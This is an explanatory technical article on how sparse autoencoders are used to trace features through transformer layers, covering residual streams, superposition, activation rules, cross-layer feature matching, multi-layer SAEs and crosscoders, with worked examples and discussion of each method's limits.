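# Sparse autoencoders for tracing information flow through transformers: how they work, what they miss and what they cost

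## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what is there to trace in a transformer?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each long vector of these numbers as a short list of active features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as apostrophes or references to court cases. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does by the computations inside it. One of their main uses is tracing a piece of information from the input text, through the model's layers, to the word the model predicts.

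Researchers began training SAEs on language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained them on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A few weeks later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic did the same with a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

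### What happens in a forward pass

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, sends the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a score (a logit) for every token that could come next. One run from text to scores is called a forward pass. The model's loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that followed, so a lower loss means better prediction.

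At every layer the model holds one vector per token position, and "activation" below means one such vector. In Pythia-70M it has 512 entries; in large models it can have tens of thousands. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the activation that passes from layer to layer the name residual stream and described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron), and each block reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in:

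h_mid = h_in + Attn(h_in)

h_out = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

These equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block that complicates the algebra without changing this description much. Because every step is an addition, the residual stream at any layer equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Tracing is possible because the terms of this sum are separate, so each block's contribution can be identified. Whatever a block adds stays in the stream until a later block writes the negative of it.

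Of the two kinds of block, only attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads. Each head computes a set of weights over the current token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of the information at those positions, and adds the sum to the stream at the current position. For example, suppose a text says that Alice and Bob go to a shop, then breaks off after "Alice gave a snack to". The name "Bob" is several positions back, and only attention can bring it forward.

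The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, associates MLP blocks with transforming features and retrieving facts, and attention with routing. A trace has to cover both, as well as the information that stays in the stream unchanged between them.

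### Why individual neurons are hard to read

Reading an activation one entry at a time mostly fails. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The residual stream is even harder to read this way, because no operation in the transformer singles out its individual entries. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the entries would be entirely different but the model's outputs would stay the same.

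Directions in activation space might carry stable meaning even if single entries don't. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction, and that the concept's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. An activation that holds several concepts at once is then approximately a weighted sum of their directions. The hypothesis has a strong form, which covers every concept, and a weak form, which covers only some. The evidence favours the weak form. Linear classifiers and interventions along single directions work for many concepts, but Barez and colleagues also list representations that researchers could not reduce to single directions, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

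Directions also allow a model to store more concepts than its activations have entries, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it deliberately by training a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. This causes interference, because an active feature now looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear function can filter out faint signals, so storing the extra features can still be worthwhile.

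Large language models may do the same, but this is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. The calculation uses a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but gives the other three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

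### The autoencoder

An SAE takes the linear picture as its working assumption and searches for the directions. Let h be an activation with d entries. The SAE has two parts:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes z, a vector with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The number of features is much larger than d. Each row of W_enc is an encoder vector, the direction that a feature reads from the activation. The decoder multiplies each column of W_dec, called a decoder vector, by its feature's strength in z, and adds the results to get the reconstruction ĥ. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4.

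Recovering thousands of strengths from a few hundred numbers is impossible in general, since infinitely many combinations fit. It becomes possible only if nearly all the strengths are zero, which is why the training loss has two terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, S penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the weight of S relative to the squared error. Stronger algorithms exist for this kind of problem, but Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it is weaker. Its encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be less likely to find structure that the model itself could not access.

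The function σ determines which features are active. Three versions are common, and all of them act on the pre-activations, W_enc h + b_enc.

ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The 2023 papers paired it with an L1 penalty, where S is the sum of the strengths. L1 provides a usable gradient for training, but the penalty increases with the strength of active features as well as their number, so the SAE learns to underestimate feature strengths, a problem called shrinkage. Researchers also have to keep the length of the decoder vectors fixed. Otherwise, the SAE could lower its penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the decoder vectors in proportion, with no gain in sparsity.

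TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets all others to zero. Gao and colleagues adopted it because it needs no sparsity penalty and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more features than others.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ. It outputs zero if the pre-activation is below θ and leaves the pre-activation unchanged if it is above. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained it with a loss that directly penalized the number of active features. For any single activation, a small change in θ usually doesn't change this loss, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero. But the average loss over many activations varies smoothly with θ, and they estimated its slope from the pre-activations close to the threshold.

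### A worked example

Suppose a two-dimensional activation is h = (1, 2) and a dictionary has three features with unit decoder vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors, as in the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues, and b_dec is zero. With no encoder bias, the pre-activations are the dot products of h with each vector: 1 for feature 1, 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 for feature 2, and −0.6 + 1.6 = 1 for feature 3. The activation points mostly along d₂, and features 1 and 3 respond only because their directions overlap with the activation's.

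| Activation rule | Strengths z | Reconstruction ĥ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | (1, 2.2, 1) | (1.72, 2.56) | 0.83 |
| ReLU, encoder bias of −1 | (0, 1.2, 0) | (0.72, 0.96) | 1.16 |
| TopK with k = 1, or JumpReLU with θ = 1.5 | (0, 2.2, 0) | (1.32, 1.76) | 0.16 |

Plain ReLU keeps the two spurious responses, so the reconstruction overshoots. A negative bias removes them but also subtracts 1 from the real feature, which makes the reconstruction worse. TopK and JumpReLU select the active features separately from estimating their strength, and they have the smallest error. Their ĥ still differs from h by (−0.32, 0.24), which no multiple of d₂ alone can correct.

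Two features can rebuild the activation (1, 2) if we ignore the encoder and choose their strengths by hand. Adding 2.08 of feature 2 to 0.42 of feature 3 gives (1, 2) up to rounding, and adding 2.5 of feature 1 to 2.5 of feature 3 gives it exactly. These combinations describe the activation's contents differently, and the activation alone doesn't determine which to choose. An L1 penalty would favor the first because its strengths have the smaller total.

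### Measuring a reconstruction

Researchers usually report three numbers. The first, L0, is the average number of features active at one token position; in the last row of the table it is 1. The second, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), is the total squared reconstruction error over many activations, divided by their total squared distance from the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio as normalised mean squared error. The example is a single activation, which has no variance, but if the mean were zero, it would contribute a squared error of 0.16 against a squared length of 5, or about 3%.

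A reconstruction with a small FVU can still leave out something important, because the rest of the model may depend on the missing 3%. To test for this directly with the remaining measure, researchers run the model, replace h with ĥ at the SAE's layer, let the later layers continue, and record how much the model's loss rises. Some papers convert the rise into a "fraction of loss recovered", with a baseline that sets the whole activation to zero. Zeroing the activation damages the model's predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2% on this scale, although GPT-4 with the reconstruction substituted in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

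Lowering L0 tends to raise FVU, and vice versa, so a figure for one means little without the other. The best trade-off between them also doesn't necessarily give the best dictionary. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited features, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by assigning each one its own feature, but nobody would learn anything from it.

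### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose an SAE at layer 12 has a feature that responds to legal language, and the feature is active at some token. This supports the claim that the feature is present at that layer, but doesn't show whether the model uses it. Even the feature's presence is relative to the SAE's dictionary, as the worked example showed. The SAE is trained only on the layer's activations, without regard to what later layers do with them. Bricken and colleagues treated this as an advantage, because effects on the output could then serve as an independent check. They took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may have no causal role.

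A single-layer SAE can't show whether the same feature is present at layers 12 and 13. Researchers normally train a separate SAE for each layer, and each dictionary numbers its features arbitrarily, so feature 800 at layer 12 has no connection with feature 800 at layer 13. To match features across layers, researchers have to compare the two dictionaries. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) do this by measuring the angle between decoder vectors in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*.

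The strongest claim is that one feature causes another, and supporting it requires an intervention or a calculation through the model's own weights. For such calculations, researchers often use transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP block's output from its input. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a feature's contribution during the forward pass and seeing what changes. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that responds to apostrophes, the logit that fell most was the one for a following "s", as in "let's". This links a feature to the model's output. To link it to a later feature, one ablates the earlier feature and checks whether the later one stops activating. Laptev and colleagues ran this as a separate experiment from their matching. They needed it because a legal-language feature at layer 13 can match one at layer 12 whether the residual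 stream carried it forward or a block at layer 13 wrote it again from other information, and the angle between the two decoder vectors would be the same in both cases.

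## How are features matched from one layer to the next?

Researchers can compare the dictionaries of two layers by running text through the model and recording when each feature is active, or by comparing the weights of the two SAEs without running the model. Comparing weights takes less computation, but it assumes that a direction keeps roughly the same meaning from one layer to the next. This is reasonable for neighbouring layers, because each block adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it.

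### Matching by activity

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, using one 24,576-feature SAE for each layer. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, more than six billion pairs in total.

Each pair of features, one from an earlier layer and one from a later layer, was scored in four ways. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two features' strengths rise and fall together. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. Sufficiency is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is, and necessity is how often the earlier one is active when the later one is.

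Suppose a feature for the word "evidence" is active on 1,000 tokens, and a feature in the next layer is active on 200 of these and nowhere else. Necessity is 1, while sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are both 0.2. The high necessity and low sufficiency suggest that the later feature is a specialised version of the earlier one. Balcells and colleagues found a real case like this, in which a layer-2 feature responded to "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a related layer-4 feature responded to evidence in court.

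A feature counted as passed through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. This threshold was chosen after an experimenter had judged which pairs of feature descriptions seemed equivalent. A feature for panic passed this test at every step from layer 0 to layer 5, but more than half the features at each layer had no such counterpart, and in the later layers about 80% had none.

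A feature with no counterpart in the next layer may have left the residual stream, or the next layer's SAE may have failed to learn it. To tell which, Balcells and colleagues projected that SAE's reconstruction error onto the missing feature's decoder vector. If the SAE had failed to learn the feature, this projection should have grown with the feature's strength. They found no sign of this, and suggested that the missing features had split or merged.

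Some pairs of earlier features also resembled the inputs of a logic gate. One feature for the Baltic region and another for names connected with Estonia were both active almost every time a later feature for Estonia was, which looks like an AND. But features can be active together because they all depend on something else, so the researchers ablated a sample of the earlier features to test whether they affected the later ones. The average effect rose with all four similarity measures, though the researchers describe these measures as only weak indicators of causal effect. The ablations could also miss real causes, because a second earlier feature may keep the later one active after the first is removed.

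Matching features by activity requires a lot of text because most features are rarely active. Even with 10 million tokens, 86% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together ten times or fewer.

### One-to-one matching of decoder vectors

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) avoided text altogether in *Mechanistic Permutability*. Their method, SAE Match, treats the dictionary at layer B as a reshuffled version of the dictionary at layer A, and looks for the reshuffling that brings the decoder vectors closest together. If d_j is the decoder vector of feature j and π is a permutation of the feature numbers, the method chooses

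π* = argmin_π Σ_j ‖d_j^A − d_π(j)^B‖² = argmax_π Σ_j d_j^A · d_π(j)^B

The two forms agree because a squared distance equals the sum of the two squared lengths minus twice the dot product, and the squared lengths add up to the same total under every permutation. If all decoder vectors have length 1, the method maximises the total cosine similarity. This is a linear assignment problem, like giving each of n workers one of n jobs at the lowest total cost, and standard solvers can handle it.

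Balagansky and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. Activation vectors in this model get longer with depth. The JumpReLU thresholds reflect this but the decoder vectors don't, so the researchers folded each threshold θ_j into its feature's weights. They multiplied the decoder vector by θ_j, divided the encoder vector and bias by θ_j, and set the threshold to 1. This doesn't change the SAE's output. For example, a feature with decoder vector d, a threshold of 2 and a pre-activation of 6 contributes 6d before folding and 3 × 2d after. But the decoder vectors now differ in length, so the matching takes into account a feature's typical strength as well as its direction. Folding improved the matches.

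A language model judged the matches by comparing written descriptions of the paired features and labeling them as the same, possibly the same or different. Almost no pairs in the first layers were labeled "same", and the share began to rise only after layer 10. In matches starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

The poor result in early layers may be due more to the SAEs than to the model. The layer 3 SAE had an L0 of 59 and the layer 4 SAE had an L0 of 125, and it is hard to match features between dictionaries that divide up activations so differently. When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar L0 values, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better.

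They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activation with one layer's SAE, renumbered the features according to π*, decoded them with the next layer's SAE and passed the result on as if the skipped layer had run. From layer 10 onwards, the model's loss rose only a little. However, a control that skipped the layer using an ordinary reconstruction, without matching, did better in the early layers and equally well in later ones. The control also had a lower loss in a separate test on layers 20 and 21. The small rise in loss may therefore mainly reflect the similarity of activations in neighbouring layers rather than the quality of the matching.

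A permutation also forces every feature to have exactly one partner. Take two features at layer A and two at layer B, with these invented cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The permutation with the highest total similarity, 1.1, pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. B2's similarity to A2 is only 0.2, although its similarity to A1 is 0.8. If A1 has split into B1 and B2, the permutation can't show the split because it gives each feature only one partner. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one to one.

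### Matching to the nearest decoder vector

Laptev and colleagues, a group that includes two of the three researchers behind SAE Match, dropped the one-to-one rule. They match a feature with unit decoder vector f to whichever feature in the other dictionary has the highest cosine similarity:

j = argmax_k (f · d_k)

Several features can now share a match, so in the example above both B1 and B2 would match A1. Balcells and colleagues had briefly tried comparing decoder vectors by cosine similarity, but dropped the method after unpromising early results. They worried that the organisation of the residual stream might change over several layers, and that comparing only weights leaves out the data passing through the model. But when Laptev and colleagues predicted layer-15 activations in Gemma 2 2B from matched layer-14 features, nearest-vector matching explained more of the variance than any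 of the permutations they tried.

They also compared each feature with the blocks inside its layer. Let f be the decoder vector of a target feature in the residual stream after layer L. They compare it with three other dictionaries: one for the residual stream before the layer (R), one for the output of the layer's MLP block (M) and one for the output of its attention block (A). For each dictionary P, the score is the cosine of the best match:

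s(P) = max_k (f · d_k^(P))

All the decoder vectors have to lie in the same space. The attention SAEs in Gemma Scope read a vector of 2,048 entries from inside the attention block, whereas the residual stream has 2,304, so Laptev and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the attention outputs. The three scores give four cases:

| Scores | Suggested origin of the target feature |
|---|---|
| High s(R), low s(M) and s(A) | Translated: it was already in the stream and passed through |
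| High s(R), and high s(M) or s(A) | Processed: it was in the stream, and a block changed or reinforced it |
| Low s(R), and high s(M) or s(A) | Newborn: a block in this layer created it |
| All three low | Unexplained by cosine similarity |

The scores that count as high or low vary by layer. To build a flow graph, one takes the best match in the previous residual stream as the new target and repeats the comparison one layer down. The graph consists of the resulting chain of residual features and any MLP or attention features that scored high along the way.

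The following example uses invented scores, where above 0.6 is high and below 0.3 is low. It starts with a legal-language feature at layer 13.

| Target feature | s(R) | s(M) | s(A) | Case | Best match in previous stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, no. 800 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.09 | Translated | Layer 12, no. 310 |
| Layer 12, no. 310 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.14 | Processed | Layer 11, no. 4502 |
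| Layer 11, no. 4502 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.17 | Newborn | None above the threshold |

The MLP block at layer 11 wrote the feature into the residual stream, the MLP block at layer 12 modified it, and layer 13 passed it on. This is still a hypothesis, because the scores come from the weights and would be the same for every text.

Chaining matches between nearby layers makes it possible to follow a feature whose direction drifts, but the first and last features in the chain may have little in common. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26°, so after three such matches the first and last vectors could be as much as 78° apart, with a cosine of about 0.22.

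A graph from Laptev and colleagues shows both the appeal of the method and this weakness. It traces a particle physics feature at layer 24 back through the earlier layers. From layer 7 to layer 16, most of the matched features concern measurements and experiments in particle physics, and after that the descriptions become more theoretical. But the match at layer 0 is described as "neglect or care in familial relationships", which seems unrelated to particle physics. At layer 7, the best MLP match scored 0.82 and the best match in the previous stream scored 0.30. The researchers classify the layer-7 feature as processed, but it would be classified as newborn if 0.30 counts as low.

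### Testing the matches on Gemma 2 2B

Laptev and colleagues first checked whether matched features are active together. They sampled 250 texts from each of four datasets of general web text, simple children's stories, mathematical text and Python code. At five random tokens per text, they took every active residual feature and recorded which of its three matches were also active. A feature went into the group "From MLP", for instance, if only its MLP match was active, and into "From nowhere" if none of the three was.

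The cosine scores differed between groups roughly as expected. When the researchers compared "From MLP" features with features whose MLP and attention matches were both active, s(A) differed significantly in every test. But s(R) also differed in 67% of the tests, although the residual match was inactive in both groups, so the scores don't separate the possible origins cleanly. The largest group overall was "From nowhere", which the researchers suggest is due to sporadic activations or matching errors.

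The mix of groups changed with depth. In layers 0 to 5, many features had no active match and the pattern was unstable. It was steadier in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, a growing share of features came from the previous residual stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP block, which suggests that the last layers create fewer new features. The researchers saw a similar three-part pattern in SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, though attention played a much larger part there. Their own attention SAEs for Gemma may have been poorly trained.

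The late layers look very different in GPT-2 small, where Balcells and colleagues found no close counterpart for about 80% of features. The two studies used different models and different matching criteria. Balcells and colleagues required a correlation of 0.95 over millions of tokens, a much stricter test than that of Laptev and colleagues, who required only that the nearest match be active at the same token. The number of features that count as persisting depends heavily on the criterion.

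The second test was causal and used 35 web texts at layers 6, 12 and 18. Laptev and colleagues ablated matched predecessors and recorded whether the target feature switched off. Removing the nearest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five nearest, so the ranking by cosine carries causal information. But part of this success is expected from the geometry. If a target's encoder vector is close to its decoder vector, subtracting from the residual stream anything that points the same way will lower the target's pre-activation.

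Removing one predecessor often did not switch off the target feature. When a target had active matches in both the stream and a block, the researchers usually had to remove all of them. In many cases the target stayed active even with no active matches, which they take as a sign of causes that their method misses. They excluded "From nowhere" features from this test, so the success rates cover only features that had an active match to begin with.

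The third test was steering, which means adding or subtracting features to change the text a model writes. The researchers picked ten features related to scientific concepts, built flow graphs from them, and suppressed the features in those graphs while the model continued a sentence about theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results for topic and coherence. Suppressing features across several layers gave a better combined score than suppressing only the original ten. A likely reason is that many small changes disturb the activations less than a single large one.

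Adding a topic was harder. When the researchers amplified matched features for themes such as weddings or religion across several layers, the topic usually became stronger but the text often became less coherent. The evidence is also limited, because each task used a single short prompt and the researchers tuned some settings by hand.

Flow graphs may still help to explain odd steering results. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy found that strongly amplifying a layer-12 feature for London made a model write about fashion shows and exhibitions. In this feature's flow graph, the matching features in earlier layers concern fashion.

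### Transitions that cosine similarity misses

All these tests start from features that have a match. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) started from causal effects instead, and checked how many of them they would have found using decoder cosines. They considered triples of features: a state feature s in the residual stream before a layer, an update feature u in the output of the layer's MLP block, and a target feature t in the residual stream after the layer. Together, s and u may produce a t that resembles neither.

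They trained three SAEs on Pythia-160M, one for each place in the triple, with the layer-7 stream as the state and the layer-8 stream as the target. They then ran 20 million tokens through the model and gave each candidate triple an interaction score. Writing z_t for the target's strength and E for an average over tokens, the score is

(E[z_t | s, u] − E[z_t | s] − E[z_t | u] + E[z_t]) / std(z_t)

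Here "| s, u" means that the average covers only tokens where both s and u are active. The score is zero if s and u each raise the target by a fixed amount and these amounts add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target averages 0.1 over all tokens, 0.5 when s is active, 0.7 when u is active and 4.0 when both are. Adding the separate increases of 0.4 and 0.6 to the overall average gives 1.1. The actual average is 2.9 higher, and dividing this difference by a standard deviation of 0.8 gives an interaction score of about 3.6.

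This score is still a correlation, so Droste and colleagues followed it with an ablation. At tokens where s and u were both active, they removed u's contribution from the MLP output, encoded the altered residual stream and measured the target's new strength z̃_t:

A_z = (E[z_t | s, u] − E[z̃_t | s, u]) / std(z_t)

A transition counted as strong if A_z was at least 2 in either direction. After filtering, 262,735 triples remained, of which 38,125 (14.5%) were strong.

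In 88.0% of these strong transitions, the target's cosine similarities with the state feature and the update feature were both below 0.7, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4. Searching only for close decoder vectors would have missed most of these transitions.

A high cosine between the update and the target was still a fairly reliable sign of a strong transition, though most strong transitions lacked one. Among the 3,211 triples with a cosine of at least 0.7, 2,254 (70.2%) were strong, nearly five times the overall rate. The MLP block probably writes the target directly in these strong cases, which make up only about 6% of all strong transitions.

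Two details of the experiment limit what can be concluded from the 88% figure. First, the ablation removes only u, so it shows that u affects t when s is present, but not that s is needed. In a separate test, Droste and colleagues ablated s in 4,096 high-ranking pairs and saw a strong effect on u in 91.9% of them, but this tests only the link from s to u. Second, many triples can share the same u and t and differ only in s, so the 38,125 transitions are not all separate effects.

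The threshold for a strong effect may also be lenient. If the standard deviation is calculated over all tokens, as the formula suggests, it is small for rare features. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand, always at strength 10, has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A change of 0.64 would count as strong, although it is only about 6% of the feature's strength when active.

The result was weaker on a larger model. For layers 21 and 22 of Gemma-3-4B, Droste and colleagues used existing SAEs and ablated only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples. Of these, 12,139 were strong. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong triples and below 0.4 in 18.9%. The 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between update and target included 68.2% of the strong transitions. The researchers didn't ablate the rest of the 231,198 triples, so we don't know what share of strong transitions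 cosines would recover across the whole set. The difference from Pythia could come from the model, the layers, the SAEs or the selection of triples.

### What a cosine match establishes

If two decoder vectors have a high cosine similarity, their features write in nearly the same direction, which is decent evidence that the features have related meanings. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), features that kept their direction across layers of Gemma 2 2B had more similar descriptions than the comparison pairs did (an average similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.32). Most of the closest matches were features for a single token, such as the name "Scott", so the result may not hold for more abstract features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found a moderate relationship within individual dictionaries, with a median rank correlation of about 0.43 between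 decoder cosine and description similarity across 136 SAEs.

Similar decoder vectors don't guarantee that two features are active together, because the encoder determines when each feature is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE feature can have the correct decoder vector but almost never be active. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues prove more generally that even if two SAEs at the same location reconstruct every activation perfectly, features whose decoder vectors have a cosine of 1 may never be active together, and features with a cosine of 0 may always be active together.

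If two features write along the same legal-language direction, but one is active only in contracts and the other only in court rulings, their cosine is 1 even though they are never active together. Two features can also have a cosine of 0 and identical activity, if their concepts have perpendicular directions but always occur together at equal strength.

Similarity between decoder vectors is an even less reliable guide to whether two features have similar causal effects. Suvorikova and colleagues compare how removing each of two features changes the model's output. If the output depends linearly on the activation, the similarity of the two effects equals the features' co-activation multiplied by the cosine between their decoder vectors after the later layers have transformed them. Two features that are never active together therefore have an effect similarity of zero, however close their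 decoder vectors are. Features with perpendicular decoder vectors can have the same effect if later layers map those vectors to the same change in the output.

A cosine match across layers is therefore best used to choose which pairs to ablate. The transitions in Pythia-160M show that a low cosine doesn't rule out a causal link, and even a high one fails to predict a strong effect in about 30% of the triples there. Matching after training also depends on arbitrary differences in how the two SAEs divide up their activations. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) try to avoid this in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* by training each layer's features to predict the next layer's, but they too rely on interventions for independent evidence.

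## Can one dictionary serve many layers?

Instead of matching dictionaries after training, researchers can train the features to correspond across layers from the start. They then have to decide what makes a feature at layer 13 the same as one at layer 12. It could write in the same direction, be active on the same tokens, or be predictable from the features at layer 12. Researchers have built a method on each definition, and the methods give different results for how many layers a feature lasts.

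### One SAE for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on residual stream activations from every layer. It has an ordinary encoder and decoder, and a token's activations at different layers are separate training examples. Each feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector for the whole model, so features don't need to be matched across layers. They trained these SAEs on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. A TopK rule kept 32 features per activation vector.

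They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream carries information forward. To test this, they turned each feature's strengths on a token into a distribution over layers. If z_j(t, ℓ) is the strength of feature j on token t at layer ℓ, then

P(ℓ | t, j) = z_j(t, ℓ) / Σ_ℓ′ z_j(t, ℓ′)

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. Lawson and colleagues compared the average variance for single tokens with the variance over all the tokens on which the feature is active.

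Suppose a feature is active on two tokens, but only at layer 2 on one and layer 8 on the other. The variance for each token is 0 and the pooled variance is 9, so the ratio is 0. If the feature were active at constant strength from layer 2 to layer 8 on both tokens, the variance for each token and the pooled variance would all be 4, so the ratio would be 1.

The real features were much closer to the first case. The variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10% of the pooled variance. The pooled variance was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features taken together, and it tended to be larger in bigger models. So a typical feature was active at few layers on any one token, but at many layers over the 10 million tokens.

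One possible reason is that the SAE learned several copies of each feature for use at different layers. Lawson and colleagues found little sign of this. The average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary ranged from 0.18 to 0.28 across models.

Another possible reason is that the model preserves the information, but in a direction that changes from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a set of learned linear maps that translate each layer's activations into the coordinates of the final layer. They expected this to make features active at more layers. On single tokens the activity spread out somewhat, but the pooled share fell to between 37 and 41%, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

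This doesn't rule out that feature directions change between layers. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may not align features that matter only to intermediate layers. The TopK rule may also exaggerate the switching, because a feature that drops from 32nd to 33rd place is set to zero even if its pre-activation has hardly changed.

### Crosscoders

Lawson and colleagues had first tried joining the activations from all layers into one long vector. They gave this up because each feature then has a single strength per token, which can't show the layers at which it is active. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, accepted this limitation. Their crosscoder adds up encoder contributions from every layer and uses a separate decoder to rebuild each one:

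z = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc^ℓ h_ℓ + b_enc)

ĥ_ℓ = W_dec^ℓ z + b_dec^ℓ

Feature i has one strength z_i but a different decoder vector d_i^ℓ at each layer. The loss is

L = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ − ĥ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i Σ_ℓ ‖d_i^ℓ‖

The penalty multiplies a feature's strength by the total length of its decoder vectors, so their length doesn't need to be fixed. Each layer a feature writes to adds to the penalty. A feature of strength 1 that writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers has a penalty of 4, the same as four single-layer features, so merging them saves dictionary entries but doesn't reduce the penalty. Lindsey and colleagues considered using the square root of the summed squared lengths, which would reduce the merged feature's penalty to 2. They chose the plain sum partly because it allows a direct comparison with the loss of ordinary SAEs.

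In Lindsey and colleagues' main example of merging, two features persist through five layers. MLP blocks at the third and fourth of these layers combine them into a third feature, which is present at the last three layers. Separate SAEs would represent this with 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, most of them linked by arrows that only show a feature persisting to the next layer, while an ideal crosscoder would need three features. Several layers can also build a feature jointly, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition, and a crosscoder can merge the pieces.

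Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. Most features had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones before and after, often tapering off gradually. The vectors' directions were more stable than chance but drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Because of such drift, a feature with a fixed direction, as in the multi-layer SAE, could switch off while the information persists. In a related experiment, they trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP block and on the block's output. Many features appeared in both places but in only loosely related directions, which suggests that MLP blocks pass on some features in a new direction.

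Crosscoders are less flexible about which layers a feature is present in. Feature i contributes z_i d_i^ℓ at layer ℓ, so its relative strength across layers is the same for every token. If a representation of legal language persists until layer 8 in contracts and layer 14 in novels, one crosscoder feature can't capture both accurately. Results from the multi-layer SAE suggest that such variation is common.

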